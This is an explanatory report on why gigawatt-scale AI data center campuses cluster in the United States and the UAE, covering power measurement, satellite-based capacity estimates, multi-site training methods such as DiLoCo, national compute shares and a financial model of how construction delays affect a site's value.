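# Why gigawatt-scale AI campuses cluster in the United States and the Gulf

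## What is a gigawatt AI campus, and where are they?

A gigawatt AI campus is a group of data center buildings on one site that can draw about 1,000 megawatts (MW) of electricity, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, to train and run artificial intelligence models. The first campuses reached that size in 2026. Three now operate at a gigawatt or more, counting the power used for cooling, and all three are in the United States. The most advanced planned campus outside the US and China is in Abu Dhabi, in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), where the first 200 MW was finished by December 2026.

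Britain, France, Japan, South Korea, Canada and India have nothing comparable in operation. Writers on international relations call such countries middle powers, meaning states with real economic and diplomatic weight that are not superpowers. By most definitions the UAE is a middle power too, so size alone doesn't explain why it has got further than several larger ones.

### Power, energy and what stands on the site

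A gigawatt (GW) measures power, the rate at which a site uses electricity. Energy is power multiplied by time, so a site that draws one gigawatt for an hour uses one gigawatt-hour. Most large data centers have two reported power figures, which news stories often mix up. IT power is the capacity available to the computing hardware alone, while facility power also includes cooling and electrical losses.

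Epoch AI, a nonprofit research group, keeps a detailed public count of large AI data centers. Its *Methodology* converts IT power to facility power by multiplying by peak PUE (power usage effectiveness). The default PUE is 1.2 for hyperscalers (companies that run very large cloud data centers, such as Google and Amazon) and 1.4 for other operators.

Amazon's campus at New Carlisle, Indiana, which the AI company Anthropic uses, has about 1,037 MW of IT power, or 1,244 MW for the whole facility after multiplying by 1.2. At full capacity for all 8,760 hours of a year, the campus would use 10.9 terawatt-hours. Epoch AI puts average consumption at 60–80% of capacity because of idle time and maintenance, so 6.5 to 8.7 terawatt-hours is more realistic. Because a facility uses more power than its IT equipment alone, a developer who promises a 1 GW campus and means facility power is promising only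 710 to 830 MW for chips.

Most of the power goes into racks, the cabinets that hold the chips. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, a standard Nvidia rack is a little over two meters tall, holds 72 graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that do most AI work) and draws over 100 kilowatts. Racks in other data centers commonly draw about 10 kilowatts. Removing the heat from such dense racks requires long rows of chillers, condensers or cooling towers outside the halls or on the roofs. Diesel generators supply power during outages, and a substation connects the site to the grid. Some campuses also have batteries or their own gas turbines.

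The first cluster at SpaceX's Colossus 2 campus in Memphis, Tennessee, had about 110,000 Nvidia processors on an estimated 239 MW of IT power. At that ratio, a gigawatt of IT power would power roughly 460,000 of them. A site in Shackelford County, Texas, covers 1,200 acres and will have ten buildings and its own gas plant, Epoch AI reported in April 2026. It belongs to Stargate, the data center programme of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank.

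### What operates and what is planned

At the end of November 2026, Epoch AI covered 99 sites with a combined 15.7 GW of IT power, or 20.4 GW of facility power. These are the five largest in operation.

| Site | Chip owner | IT power | Facility power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceX | 1,246 MW | about 1,680 MW |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | 1,037 MW | about 1,240 MW |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | 824 MW | about 1,180 MW |
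| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | 676 MW | about 810 MW |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | 636 MW | about 760 MW |

The facility figures for New Carlisle, Prometheus and Atlanta use the default ratio of 1.2. The Abilene figure is an estimated 147 MW per building multiplied by eight buildings. Only two sites exceed a gigawatt on IT power alone.

The largest site that Epoch AI named outside the United States in late November was DayOne Nusajaya in Johor, Malaysia, at 473 MW. American sites have held the record for computing capacity since August 2024, according to Epoch AI's list of successive leaders. The record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, so a country that plans to match today's largest campus is aiming for a size that will soon be ordinary.

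The largest planned sites are also American. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, dated 6 November, puts Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin first, at 2,263 MW of IT power by 2028. New Carlisle follows at 1,925 MW, then a Stargate site in New Mexico at 1,750 MW and Meta's Hyperion in Louisiana at 1,632 MW. The ranking includes planned sites only if construction has started and completion looks likely, which excludes the 6 GW campus in Cochise County, Arizona, that Elon Musk named Colossus 3 in late November. Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 3 Named for 6 GW Cochise County Data Center* (2026) describes it as still a proposal before the county.

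Projected dates for US sites are not always reliable. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) forecast that five US sites would pass 1 GW of facility power by July 2026. Prometheus and the Atlanta site had still not done so at the end of November, even at the higher ratio of 1.4.

Two figures for Colossus 2 are in circulation, 946 MW and 1,246 MW. The lower one comes from Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, a page last updated in August. It describes the site in mid-June, when the third building had half a roof, and forecasts that building's completion for February 2027. Winer (2026), in *In ~30 days one single SpaceX data center will have more AI*, explains that imagery of 28 October showed three buildings in operation, and the estimate rose to 1,246 MW. The estimate rose because the site had grown, about four months ahead of the forecast, not because the earlier figure was wrong.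 Epoch's pages did not reflect the change until the end of November, so the ranking of 6 November still has New Carlisle in first place.

On 6 December Musk wrote that the site would roughly double again within about 30 days. Winer calculates that this would bring it to 2.5 GW, well above Epoch's projection of 1,776 MW for early 2027. Musk's earlier claims about timing are a reason for caution. In January 2026 he announced that Colossus 2 had reached a gigawatt, but 3DTested reported that satellite images showed about 350 MW of cooling. Five months later the site's estimated IT power was still 946 MW.

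### Measuring a campus from above

Companies rarely publish a site's power capacity, so nearly all these figures are outside estimates. Epoch AI starts from news reports, company statements and satellite images, and looks for the cooling equipment, backup generators and substation that distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse. Analysts then count the cooling units and fans. They estimate cooling capacity from the number and size of the fans, using a statistical model fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. They then divide that capacity by a factor that allows for heat from other equipment to estimate IT power.

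Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, is a best case for the method. One building has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, and the model estimates their capacity at 210.5 MW. The water flow listed in a permit for the site converts to almost exactly the same number.

Air quality permits also help, because diesel generators and gas turbines both need them, and the applications often list every generator with its capacity, sometimes with blueprints. When the number of chips is known, Epoch AI prefers to multiply it by the server power per chip and add 14% for other equipment. This method is more reliable, but analysts seldom have the inputs.

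Epoch AI reckons that its estimates of IT power fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. That range is 890 to 1,740 MW for Colossus 2 and 740 to 1,450 MW for New Carlisle, so the order of the top two is uncertain. Mistaking one kind of cooling equipment for another can cause much larger errors. When the analysts treated the air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Wisconsin site as cooling towers, the model's estimate for a single building was an impossible 1.5 GW. Epoch AI also revises its dates. Its *Changelog* records that it pushed back its timeline for Abilene after an April 2026 post by Oracle implied that only 200 MW was running there.

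The ranking also depends on how a site's boundary is drawn. Epoch AI counts buildings as one data center if they share an owner or operator and lie within roughly 10 km of each other. The research firm SemiAnalysis groups linked campuses across a whole region. By that method, Google's clusters around Omaha and Columbus, Ohio, ranked first in early 2026, according to *Data Centers 2026*, from the newsletter datacenterrichness. Those clusters are also American, so the leaders are in the United States under either method.

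A more serious limitation is that the database held only an estimated 46% of the world's deployed AI computing capacity on 3 December 2026, with a range of 30% to 79%. Sites under 100 MW are hard to find, and permits are easier to search in some countries than in others, which probably tilts the count toward the United States. Epoch AI applies a lower size threshold abroad to offset this. A gigawatt campus in Europe or the Gulf would still be hard to miss, because it has acres of cooling equipment and companies are eager to announce such projects. China is the exception, because information about its computing is so thin that Federal Reserve staff (2026) treat Epoch's Chinese figures as a lower bound.

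### Who holds the world's AI compute

National shares of AI compute (the combined capacity of AI chips) can be estimated from customs records, which show where most advanced AI chips go because nearly all of them pass through Taiwan for packaging. From these records, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the compute added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. The gap is growing, with the American share of new compute at 78% in the first half of 2026, according to 何 (2026), *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*.

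Europe has nearly 5%, or about 2 GW, according to a September 2026 estimate from Bruegel, a Brussels think tank. Winer checked the underlying list of sites and found that almost half of this capacity is outside the European Union, including 656 MW in Norway. The 27 member states together have 1,074 MW, including capacity due by the end of 2026, which is less than Colossus 2 alone. Bruegel also estimates that the United States has nearly 18 times Europe's capacity, which would put the American share above 80%, so shares from different measures can be combined only roughly. Germany, Japan and France, traditional leaders in scientific computing, had slipped to marginal roles in Epoch AI's data on AI clusters by May 2025.

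The Gulf's share has to be inferred. If 2 GW is nearly 5% of the world total, the 200 MW finished in Abu Dhabi is about half of one percent. Saudi sites would add to that.

Some published rankings place the Gulf far higher. Voronoi (2025) ranked the UAE second in the world, with computing power equal to more than 23 million Nvidia H100s, the chip commonly used as a unit of AI compute. The same ranking gave the country about 188,000 chips, which would make each one equal to more than 120 H100s. In late 2025, Epoch AI estimated that all the AI chips delivered to customers worldwide totaled roughly 15 million H100-equivalents, so the UAE figure makes sense only if it includes unbuilt clusters.

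China comes second by national share and has no known gigawatt AI campus. Liang (2026) reported in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* that China had three of the sixty or so largest sites in August 2026. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a large campus in Inner Mongolia that runs at 170 MW of IT power, which Epoch AI expects to rise to 351 MW by early 2028. The campus has fewer and weaker chips than Colossus 2, with between 5 and 6% of the compute now estimated for that site. The main constraint on China is a shortage of advanced chips, so it is a poor comparison for countries that can buy Nvidia's products freely.

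China's share is smaller when measured by ownership. Epoch AI found that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the computing power of leading AI chips at the end of 2025, but that figure excludes smuggled chips, which may make up a third of the country's total.

### Gigawatt projects announced elsewhere

Planned sites are spread far more evenly than operating ones. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* lists almost 24 GW of large projects outside the United States, Europe and China, more than the 21 GW it projects for Europe in 2031. The table compares four of the best-known announcements with what has happened since. The entries on construction starts and customers for France, India and Canada are based on what the backers said at launch.

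| Project | Announced | Under construction | Operating | Customer named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAE: Abu Dhabi | 5 GW, including a 1 GW Stargate phase (May 2025) | Yes | At most 200 MW, finished by December 2026 | OpenAI |
| France: Fouju, near Paris | 1.4 GW (May 2025) | Start planned for second half of 2026 | No | Mistral AI, a partner in the venture |
| India: Visakhapatnam | About 1 GW (October 2025) | Spending planned for 2026–2030 | No | Google, also the investor |
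| Canada: Wonder Valley, Alberta | 7.5 GW (December 2024) | Not at launch | No | None at launch |

Of the four, only Abu Dhabi has both finished capacity and an outside customer, though 96% of its announced 5 GW has yet to be built. It stands out because its first 200 MW is part of a gigawatt phase already under way. Its running capacity alone would not set it apart. The Malaysian site at Nusajaya is more than twice the size of Abu Dhabi's first phase, and Stargate Norway, in Narvik, should have 230 MW by the end of 2026. Abu Dhabi also has potential customers abroad. AGSI's *The U.S. Data Center Struggle and the Gulf Offer* describes Silicon Valley companies exploring moving some computing overseas, with Saudi Arabia and the UAE competing to host it.

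Schmidt and Joyner (2026), in *Revealed*, counted about 800 planned data centers of all kinds across 32 European countries, but warned that many may never open. The largest AI site due to be running in the EU by the end of 2026, at Béthune in northern France, has 120 MW of capacity, about a tenth as much as Colossus 2.

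## Why build a gigawatt on one site?

Training an AI model usually requires all the chips to exchange results every few seconds, which is easiest when they share a site. However, Google and Microsoft train models across linked sites, and much of a campus's work is not large-scale training. A country that cannot offer a gigawatt in one place may therefore be able to offer it across several sites, with some drawbacks.

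### How training ties chips together

Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, in a series of steps. In each step, the chips process a large batch of data and compute a gradient, which gives how to adjust each parameter to reduce the model's errors. In the standard method, data parallelism, each group of chips holds a full copy of the model and processes part of the batch. The groups then exchange and average their gradients and apply the same update. The next step has to wait for that exchange, because otherwise the copies would diverge.

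One slow connection or chip holds up the whole training job while the other processors sit idle, as Mark Russinovich, chief technology officer of Microsoft's Azure cloud, explains in the company's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*. Hardware failures also hold up the job. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues (2026) simulated clusters in which each chip failed once a year on average. At that rate, a gigawatt campus with 460,000 processors would have a failure about every 70 seconds. In a simulated cluster of 1.2 million chips, conventional training did useful work only 27% of the time, or 58% if the job could continue without the failed hardware.

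The largest models don't fit on one chip, so engineers divide the layers, and the calculations inside each layer, among neighboring chips that pass intermediate results to each other many times within a training step. Even short distances matter for this traffic. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) calls the speed of light a key bottleneck, and the company gave its Fairwater data centers two stories partly to shorten the cables. Under plans for distributed training, this traffic stays inside each site and only the gradients travel long distances.

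### The data in one step

For a model with a trillion parameters, a full set of 16-bit gradients is 16 trillion bits, or two terabytes. If a copy of the model occupies 1,000 GPUs, each has to send 16 gigabits. Fairwater's network gives every GPU 800 gigabits per second, so sending the gradients once takes about 0.02 seconds. Practical averaging schemes send roughly twice as much, which takes about 0.04 seconds.

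Between sites, the time depends on the link. The capacity in the table's first row comes from a design by Epoch AI, and the other three come from industry sources. *How we evolved Google's global and data center networks*, by Google network engineers Koley and Singh (2026), gives the middle two as examples of cloud connections. The slowest is the top of the range in a recent Google experiment.

| Link between sites | Time to send 16 trillion bits |
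|---|---|
| 6,000 terabits per second | 0.003 seconds |
| 3.2 terabits per second | 5 seconds |
| 100 gigabits per second | 160 seconds |
| 5 gigabits per second | 53 minutes |

The main obstacle to splitting a training run between sites is the capacity of the link, which a company can increase by laying more fiber. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* puts the computing time for each step of a very large run at about five seconds. If computing and sending did not overlap, a link of 3.2 terabits per second would double the length of the run, and a 100-gigabit link would make it 33 times as long. Distance adds much less. Light in optical fiber takes five microseconds per kilometer, so a round trip between sites 1,000 km apart would add 0.01 seconds to each step, or about 0.2%.

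### The forecast of 4 to 16 GW

The largest training runs may outgrow single campuses in any case. EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a white paper that the American electricity industry's research institute wrote with Epoch AI, forecasts that the largest runs of 2030 will each draw 4 to 16 GW, including cooling. It divides the growth in training compute (the total number of calculations) by the growth in two factors that reduce the power needed:

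power growth = compute growth ÷ (efficiency growth × duration growth)

Training compute for leading models has grown 4.2-fold a year since 2018, and EPRI assumes it will continue to grow at that rate, within a range of 3.6- to 4.9-fold. EPRI expects the calculations per unit of energy to rise by 33–52% a year, where the upper figure assumes a switch to less precise 8-bit numbers. Longer runs also reduce the power needed by spreading the same work over more days, but EPRI expects their duration to grow by only 10–20% a year, down from 26% or more. Many runs already last about 100 days, and a run of more than 14 or 15 months would be overtaken by one that started later on better chips.

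With middle values, the formula gives 4.2 ÷ (1.42 × 1.15), or about 2.6-fold growth a year. EPRI drew random values from each range many times, and the middle 80% of results fell between 2.2 and 2.9. Starting from roughly 100 MW in early 2025, that implies 1 to 2 GW by 2028 and 4 to 16 GW by 2030.

The weakest assumption is that companies will build bigger clusters when they can't make runs longer. They might accept slower growth in compute instead, as EPRI acknowledges. The forecast also doesn't consider whether enough power can be supplied, and the top of its range is over 1% of all US generating capacity. If power demand keeps growing at its historical rate of 2.2-fold a year, it will be near the bottom of the range. That would still exceed the roughly 2.7 GW of facility power planned for Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin.

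### Training across linked campuses

Google has trained models across several sites for years. Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, told the trade publication DCD that Gemini Ultra, the largest of the first Gemini models, was trained "across multiple sites, and multiple clusters within those sites". According to EPRI, Gemini 1.5 used data centers in separate metropolitan areas. Google has not disclosed how far apart they were, but it has reportedly linked clusters 15 to 50 miles apart.

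The network has since grown. Vahdat and Lohmeyer (2026), in *What's next in Google AI infrastructure*, write that Google can connect 134,000 of its newest training chips in one data center and more than a million across several sites. They don't name a model trained at that scale. The motive for connecting sites is electricity. Koley and Singh point out that power is far harder to move than data, and that pooling campuses gets around the power limit of any one of them.

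Microsoft also says the availability of land and power made it necessary to spread work across its linked Fairwater sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta, which are several states apart. It deployed 120,000 miles of dedicated fiber, some new and some repurposed, but gives no figure for the training time lost to distance. In an earlier test cited by Epoch AI, Nvidia trained a 340-billion-parameter model in two data centers 1,000 km apart.

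Epoch AI modeled a hypothetical 10 GW run that trains a 72-trillion-parameter model across 23 sites, connected by a 4,800 km fiber network. Each site draws 300 to 800 MW and is near an American gas plant with spare capacity. The sites compute for about five seconds, then pass gradients around the ring. Light takes 24 milliseconds to make the trip, and the whole exchange takes about 220 milliseconds with links of 6,000 terabits per second. Training would take at most 5% longer, even if the sites never sent data while computing. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centers.

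The same figures can be scaled down to ten 100 MW sites on a 2,000 km ring. With five-second steps and the same 5% limit, a trillion-parameter model would need links of about 67 terabits per second, which two fiber pairs could carry. A model ten times larger would need about 13 pairs, which could share the same trench. At Epoch AI's price of $53,000 per kilometer, laying the cable would cost about $106 million, compared with $12 billion to build a gigawatt of data centers. The estimate doesn't account for the difficulty of getting permission for the route.

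Network cost is therefore a poor explanation for the preference for giant campuses. Epoch AI gives more practical reasons. Long links add points of failure and complicate the software that saves progress and schedules work. Every site also needs its own permits and skilled workers. A single campus is also a hedge, because it can run any method that works across distant sites, while a future method that needs more communication might work only on a campus.

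### Synchronizing less often

Other methods reduce the need for fast links. In DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication), each site trains its own copy of the model for a set number of steps and then sends only the net change in its parameters. A coordinator averages the changes and returns an updated model. A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, sends the model in fragments at staggered times and compresses each value to 4 bits. For the trillion-parameter model above, sending 4-bit values once every 24 steps would require an average of about 33 gigabits per second in each direction, roughly a hundredth of the rate needed to send full gradients at every step.

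Sites using these versions still had to wait for each other. Decoupled DiLoCo, which Google published in April 2026, removes that wait. Its coordinator combines whatever updates have arrived and gives more weight to sites that have processed more data. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard 2026) reports that Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions on links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second, more than 20 times faster than conventional synchronization would have been. In other tests, models trained this way averaged 64.1% on a set of benchmarks, against 64.4% for conventional training. In simulations with eight data centers, the method needed 0.84 gigabits per second instead of 198.

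It also tolerates failures better. Douillard and colleagues found that dividing the work among eight independent groups raised the share of time spent on useful work to 88% in the simulated cluster of 1.2 million chips. This advantage would apply on a single campus too.

Model quality falls when the coordinator moves on too soon. In one test on two generations of chips, it went ahead as soon as any one group had reported. The average score on image tasks fell from 37.6 to 25.7, and text scores fell by three points. Adding a short wait recovered most of the loss on images and all of it on text, without leaving chips idle.

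The larger uncertainty is whether the method works for much bigger models. Douillard and colleagues matched conventional training on models of up to 9 billion parameters. Google has trained a model across four regions, but a trillion-parameter model would be more than 80 times as large. Douillard calls the method practical for production, but *Google Explores Distributed AI Training* (Miller, 2026) still described it as research in July.

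*A Link Budget for Learning* (Reddy, 2026), a small simulation study, found that sending 5 bits per value instead of 16 tripled the number of updates a 1,000 km link could carry. With 4-bit values, however, rounding errors accumulated, and the model's error was 86% higher after 640 exchanges, which suggests that rounding could cause problems in longer runs. The problem disappeared when the coordinator applied the same rounded update to its own copy. The model had only 22,000 parameters, and nobody has yet measured how much precision a large language model needs late in training.

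### How much of a campus trains models

AI companies have to divide their chips between training models and inference, which means running finished models for users. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI had about 1.9 GW of computing capacity at the end of 2025 and split its compute that year roughly evenly between inference and research and development. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's 2025 compute spending at $4.1 billion for research and training and $2.7 billion for inference, a split that leans more toward research than OpenAI's.

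Only a small part of the research share goes to the runs that produce released models. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that part at 9.6% for OpenAI in 2024, 12.3% for Z.ai and 22.6% for MiniMax, both Chinese developers. If OpenAI's ratio held in 2025, its final runs took about 5% of all its compute that year. A run needs a larger share of the chips while it is under way. If a single 100-day run used that 5%, it would occupy about 18% of the company's chips.

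The remaining research compute goes to experiments of many sizes, synthetic data and models that are never released. Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for succeeding, also takes a growing share. Epoch AI notes that generating synthetic data and attempting tasks are easier to split across sites than the initial training on large datasets.

Inference doesn't require a gigawatt on one site. Each request runs on a small group of chips, independently of other users' requests, so a company can add capacity wherever power is available. EPRI cites a US Department of Energy report that found operators could route individual requests according to local grid conditions, with little effect on users when a quick answer isn't essential. The chips that hold a model do need to be close together, but even a 100 MW site would have about 510 of Nvidia's 72-GPU racks.

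Companies still put mixed workloads on very large campuses, and the owner can decide later whether to use the whole campus for one training run. Amazon's New Carlisle site had over 600 MW of IT power in late 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). That would be more than 40% of the estimated 1.4 GW available to Anthropic. EPRI reports that the full campus will be able to support a single massive training run, but that Amazon may use it for smaller models or inference if such runs prove unnecessary.

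### Ten sites of 100 MW

A country that offers ten 100 MW sites instead of a single gigawatt site has almost no technical disadvantage for inference and little for most research. A large training run would, in theory, take up to 5% longer and need extra fiber worth about 1% of construction costs. The disadvantage is probably larger in practice, because the developer must manage ten grid connections and ten sets of permits, and delays are expensive.

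The commercial disadvantage is more serious. Epoch AI expects companies to choose the largest single sites they can get and to link smaller ones only when they have no alternative. Even then, they may want sites larger than 100 MW. The smallest site in Epoch AI's 10 GW design has 300 MW, and its *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) describes a 10 GW training run divided into ten blocks of about a gigawatt each. Three or four sites of 300 MW would be easier to sell than ten of 100 MW. Dispersal can also have advantages, and the UAE has since moved toward it.

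Too little total capacity is a harder limit than having that capacity spread across several sites. Ten such sites would supply between a sixteenth and a quarter of the power that EPRI forecasts for the largest training run of 2030, no matter how well the fiber between them worked.

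## What makes one site more valuable than another?

The date when the chips start running affects a data center's value more than its electricity price, taxes or climate. *The Compute Coalition*, a June 2026 paper from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy), reached this result with a financial model of the same 100 MW data center in ten countries. The result depends on high computing prices, and rental prices in 2026 suggest that speed is worth even more than the paper calculated. The model is less useful for explaining where gigawatt campuses go, because it doesn't cover how much power each country can supply.

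### How the Carnegie model works

The hypothetical data center belongs to a hyperscaler, stands on undeveloped land and holds Nvidia's GB200 processors in 72-GPU racks. Phillips-Robins and colleagues placed it in Australia, Canada, Finland, France, Germany, India, South Korea, the UAE, Britain and the United States. For each country they estimated the cost of equipment, construction, electricity, maintenance and staff, along with taxes and the time needed to get power. They did this twice, once assuming the owner waits for a grid connection and once assuming the site starts with its own small gas turbines or engines and connects to the grid later. The published results average the two.

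Revenue comes from renting out the processors. The price starts at $10 per processor-hour, and customers pay for 70% of the hours. A facility of this size holds roughly 40,000 processors, so it earns about $200 million a month when it first reaches full capacity. The price drops as newer chips appear, and monthly revenue can fall to tens of millions of dollars before the owner replaces the chips after four years. The calculation covers three of these cycles:

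life-cycle value = discounted cash flows over 12 years + discounted terminal value

Terminal value is an estimate of what the business is worth after the 12 years. The Carnegie team set it at eight times average yearly earnings before interest, tax and depreciation. Discounting reduces future sums by about 6% a year, roughly what capital costs a large technology company after inflation. The total for the American data center is about $10 billion.

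### What a delay costs

The table shows how much life-cycle value the American data center loses when one factor changes. The right-hand column multiplies the Carnegie figures by ten and is only an illustration.

| Change | Loss at 100 MW | Illustration for 1 GW |
|---|---|---|
| 18-month delay | $877 million | $8.8 billion |
| One-year delay | $543 million | $5.4 billion |
| Doubled electricity price | $441 million | $4.4 billion |
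| Six-month delay | $353 million | $3.5 billion |
| No state tax incentives | $338 million | $3.4 billion |
| Moderate tariffs on servers | $172 million | $1.7 billion |
| Hot climate, compared with Finland's | $60 million | $0.6 billion |
| Doubled gas price, on-site version only | $20 million | $0.2 billion |

Phillips-Robins and colleagues expect the economics to be similar at 1 GW, because most costs rise in proportion to computing capacity. The costs of substations and grid connections don't, but they are a small part of the total.

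A year's delay costs $543 million, not the $2.4 billion that the site could earn in a year at its starting rate, because a late opening postpones revenue rather than canceling it. Nearly all the modeled loss comes from discounting. At a 6% discount rate, $10 billion that arrives a year late is worth $9.43 billion, a loss of about $570 million, which is close to the modeled loss. A developer that borrows at 10% would lose about 9% of a site's value in a year instead of 5.5%. The calculation leaves out the customers that an AI company might lose to a rival whose chips arrived first, although the Carnegie paper gives this as a major reason to hurry.

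The one-year figure may also be somewhat low because the model discounts in whole years. One extra month of delay can move a chip purchase worth billions into the following year, which lowers the estimated cost of the delay. A three-month delay costs $178 million, which would add up to about $710 million over a year at the same rate.

### Why other costs matter less

IT equipment accounts for about 70% of the upfront cost in the Epoch AI breakdown behind the model, and about 80% in one from Bank of America. Chips cost much the same everywhere, so countries can compete on upfront cost only through the remaining 20–30%, and land is only about 1% of the total. A country that could build everything except the IT equipment for a fifth less would save 4–6% of the upfront cost. India has much lower construction and labor costs than the United States, but it still comes out behind because its timelines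 are longer.

Electricity costs little compared with the revenue from the chips. At the model's American price of 7.5 cents per kilowatt-hour, 100 MW of power for a year costs $66 million, less than 3% of revenue at the starting rate. Phillips-Robins and colleagues conclude that a company should be willing to pay double the American power price to open a year sooner.

However, this comparison starts from the low American price. Industrial power costs about three times as much in Britain. The modeled losses rise in proportion to the price, so tripling the American price would cost about $880 million, as much as an 18-month delay. Electricity prices may therefore matter more when choosing between countries than the American results suggest.

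A large enough fall in revenue would also make doubled electricity prices more costly than a year's delay. The cost of a delay is a share of the site's value, so it shrinks when the site earns less, while the electricity bill stays the same. In the model, 5% more revenue adds about 8.5% to the site's value. If the same ratio applies when revenue falls, a drop of about 11% would make the two equally costly.

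### What buyers pay for speed

SemiAnalysis has published several estimates of annual revenue per gigawatt. In December 2025, *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis* (Pandey, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel, 2025) estimated $10–12 billion for an AI cloud. *SpaceX 10GW in 2027* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Nanos, 2026) added more figures in August. The table compares these estimates with the Carnegie data center's starting rate.

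| Source of revenue | Per gigawatt per year |
|---|---|
| AI cloud, December 2025 | $10–12 billion |
| Chip rental at $3 per GPU-hour, August 2026 | about $12 billion |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | about $14 billion |
| Carnegie data center, starting rate | about $24 billion |
| SpaceX capacity available within 3–5 months | $30–50 billion |
| Sales of AI output by OpenAI or Anthropic | over $100 billion |

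The Carnegie rate is twice that of an ordinary rental because it uses on-demand prices, which are usually higher than what large customers pay under multi-year contracts. The rate also falls steeply as the chips age, so the gap is probably much smaller over four years.

SpaceX's prices are the closest thing to a market price for speed. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expect the company to charge two to three and a half times what Microsoft receives from OpenAI, because few others can supply so much capacity so soon. That premium is $16–36 billion per gigawatt per year, at least three times the $5.4 billion that a year's delay costs in the scaled-up Carnegie figures. The premium may not last, because Anthropic and Google can cancel their SpaceX deals with 90 days' notice and would have little reason to keep paying such prices once the shortage eased.

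The figure of over $100 billion comes from a simulation of chips serving paying customers, and the money would go to the AI company rather than the data center's owner. An AI company that used half its computing for research, as OpenAI did in 2025, would earn about half as much per gigawatt overall.

These estimates lead to very different views of on-site power. *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* (Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) estimates that a plant for a gigawatt of IT power would cost about $5 billion, which an AI company could earn back from 20 days of sales. If the plant saved one year, its benefit would be $5.4 billion by the scaled-up Carnegie figures, barely more than its cost. Buyers are acting as if the higher estimate is closer to the truth. Gas turbine makers have few delivery slots left before 2030, and one buyer agreed to pay 16%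 above the original fixed price, or 46% with all costs included, to take over an earlier slot.

### Time to power by country

The Carnegie timelines run from project approval, when a developer has its permits and knows how it will get power, to when the first chips start running. The UAE is fastest at 22 months, followed by the United States at 24. Britain takes 34 months, South Korea 40 and Germany 42. Most of the other countries take two to three years.

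The ranking by value is similar, with the UAE first, the United States second and Germany last. Finland, Canada and India complete the top five. The order is sensitive to timing. If American projects took a year longer, the United States would drop to fifth, and if they were nine months faster, it would overtake the UAE. India would rise from fifth to second if it cut a year from its timeline. An 18-month delay would drop the UAE to fourth, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues left the effects of the Iran war out of their main results.

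The countries change rank so easily because their values are close together. A data center in the UAE is worth only 3.5%, or about $350 million, more than one in the United States. A year's delay lowers the American site's value by 5.5% and puts it behind India, so the top five must lie within about nine percentage points of each other. The UAE's two-month lead would be worth only about $120 million at the model's rate for short delays. Most of its advantage must therefore come from taxes or other costs, or from the model's discounting in whole years.

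The timelines are partly judgment. For the United States, Phillips-Robins and colleagues started with 20 projects in Epoch AI's database, which took an average of 13 months to first operation with on-site power and 25 months with grid power. They raised these figures to 18 and 30 months because grid queues were growing and the database might overrepresent unusually fast sites, then published the midpoint, 24 months. They are less confident in their estimates for the other countries. Their 39-month figure for grid power in India relies mainly on two projects by the data center company Colt.

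The UAE estimate depends largely on Epoch AI's forecast for the Stargate campus in Abu Dhabi. The first 200 MW there took at most 19 months from the announcement, so the forecast looks reasonable so far.

The estimates also leave out the search for a site and the early work on land and permits, which companies seldom disclose. One industry operator told the Carnegie team that specialist firms often do this work in advance at several sites at once, so getting power is the bigger bottleneck. Still, the early stages can take years. Colt needed six years from buying land in Mumbai to opening a data center there, whereas its two projects behind the Indian estimate had timelines of about three and a half years. The model may therefore underestimate the time needed in any country where the slow part comes before approval.

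Averaging the grid and on-site timelines also hides a large difference within the United States. A project with on-site power takes 18 months, less than the UAE average, while one that waits for the grid takes 30. Phillips-Robins and colleagues write that without on-site power, American timelines would look more like Germany's. On-site power is becoming more common, and in *US Grid Constraints*, Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues (2026) expect that by 2028 it will supply more than half of the data center capacity added each year in the United States.

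### How fast gigawatt campuses go up

Epoch AI measures construction time from when satellite images or permits show land clearing to when the first building starts operating and when the whole campus passes 1 GW of facility power. If images show only a finished roof, Epoch AI assumes the building will take another 150 days to start operating, or longer if cooling or power equipment is missing.

Epoch AI (2025) reported in November that gigawatt campuses could take two years or less to build, an estimate that relied on forecasts because no campus had yet reached a gigawatt. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) gives a range of just over one year to about 3.6 years for the sites in the database.

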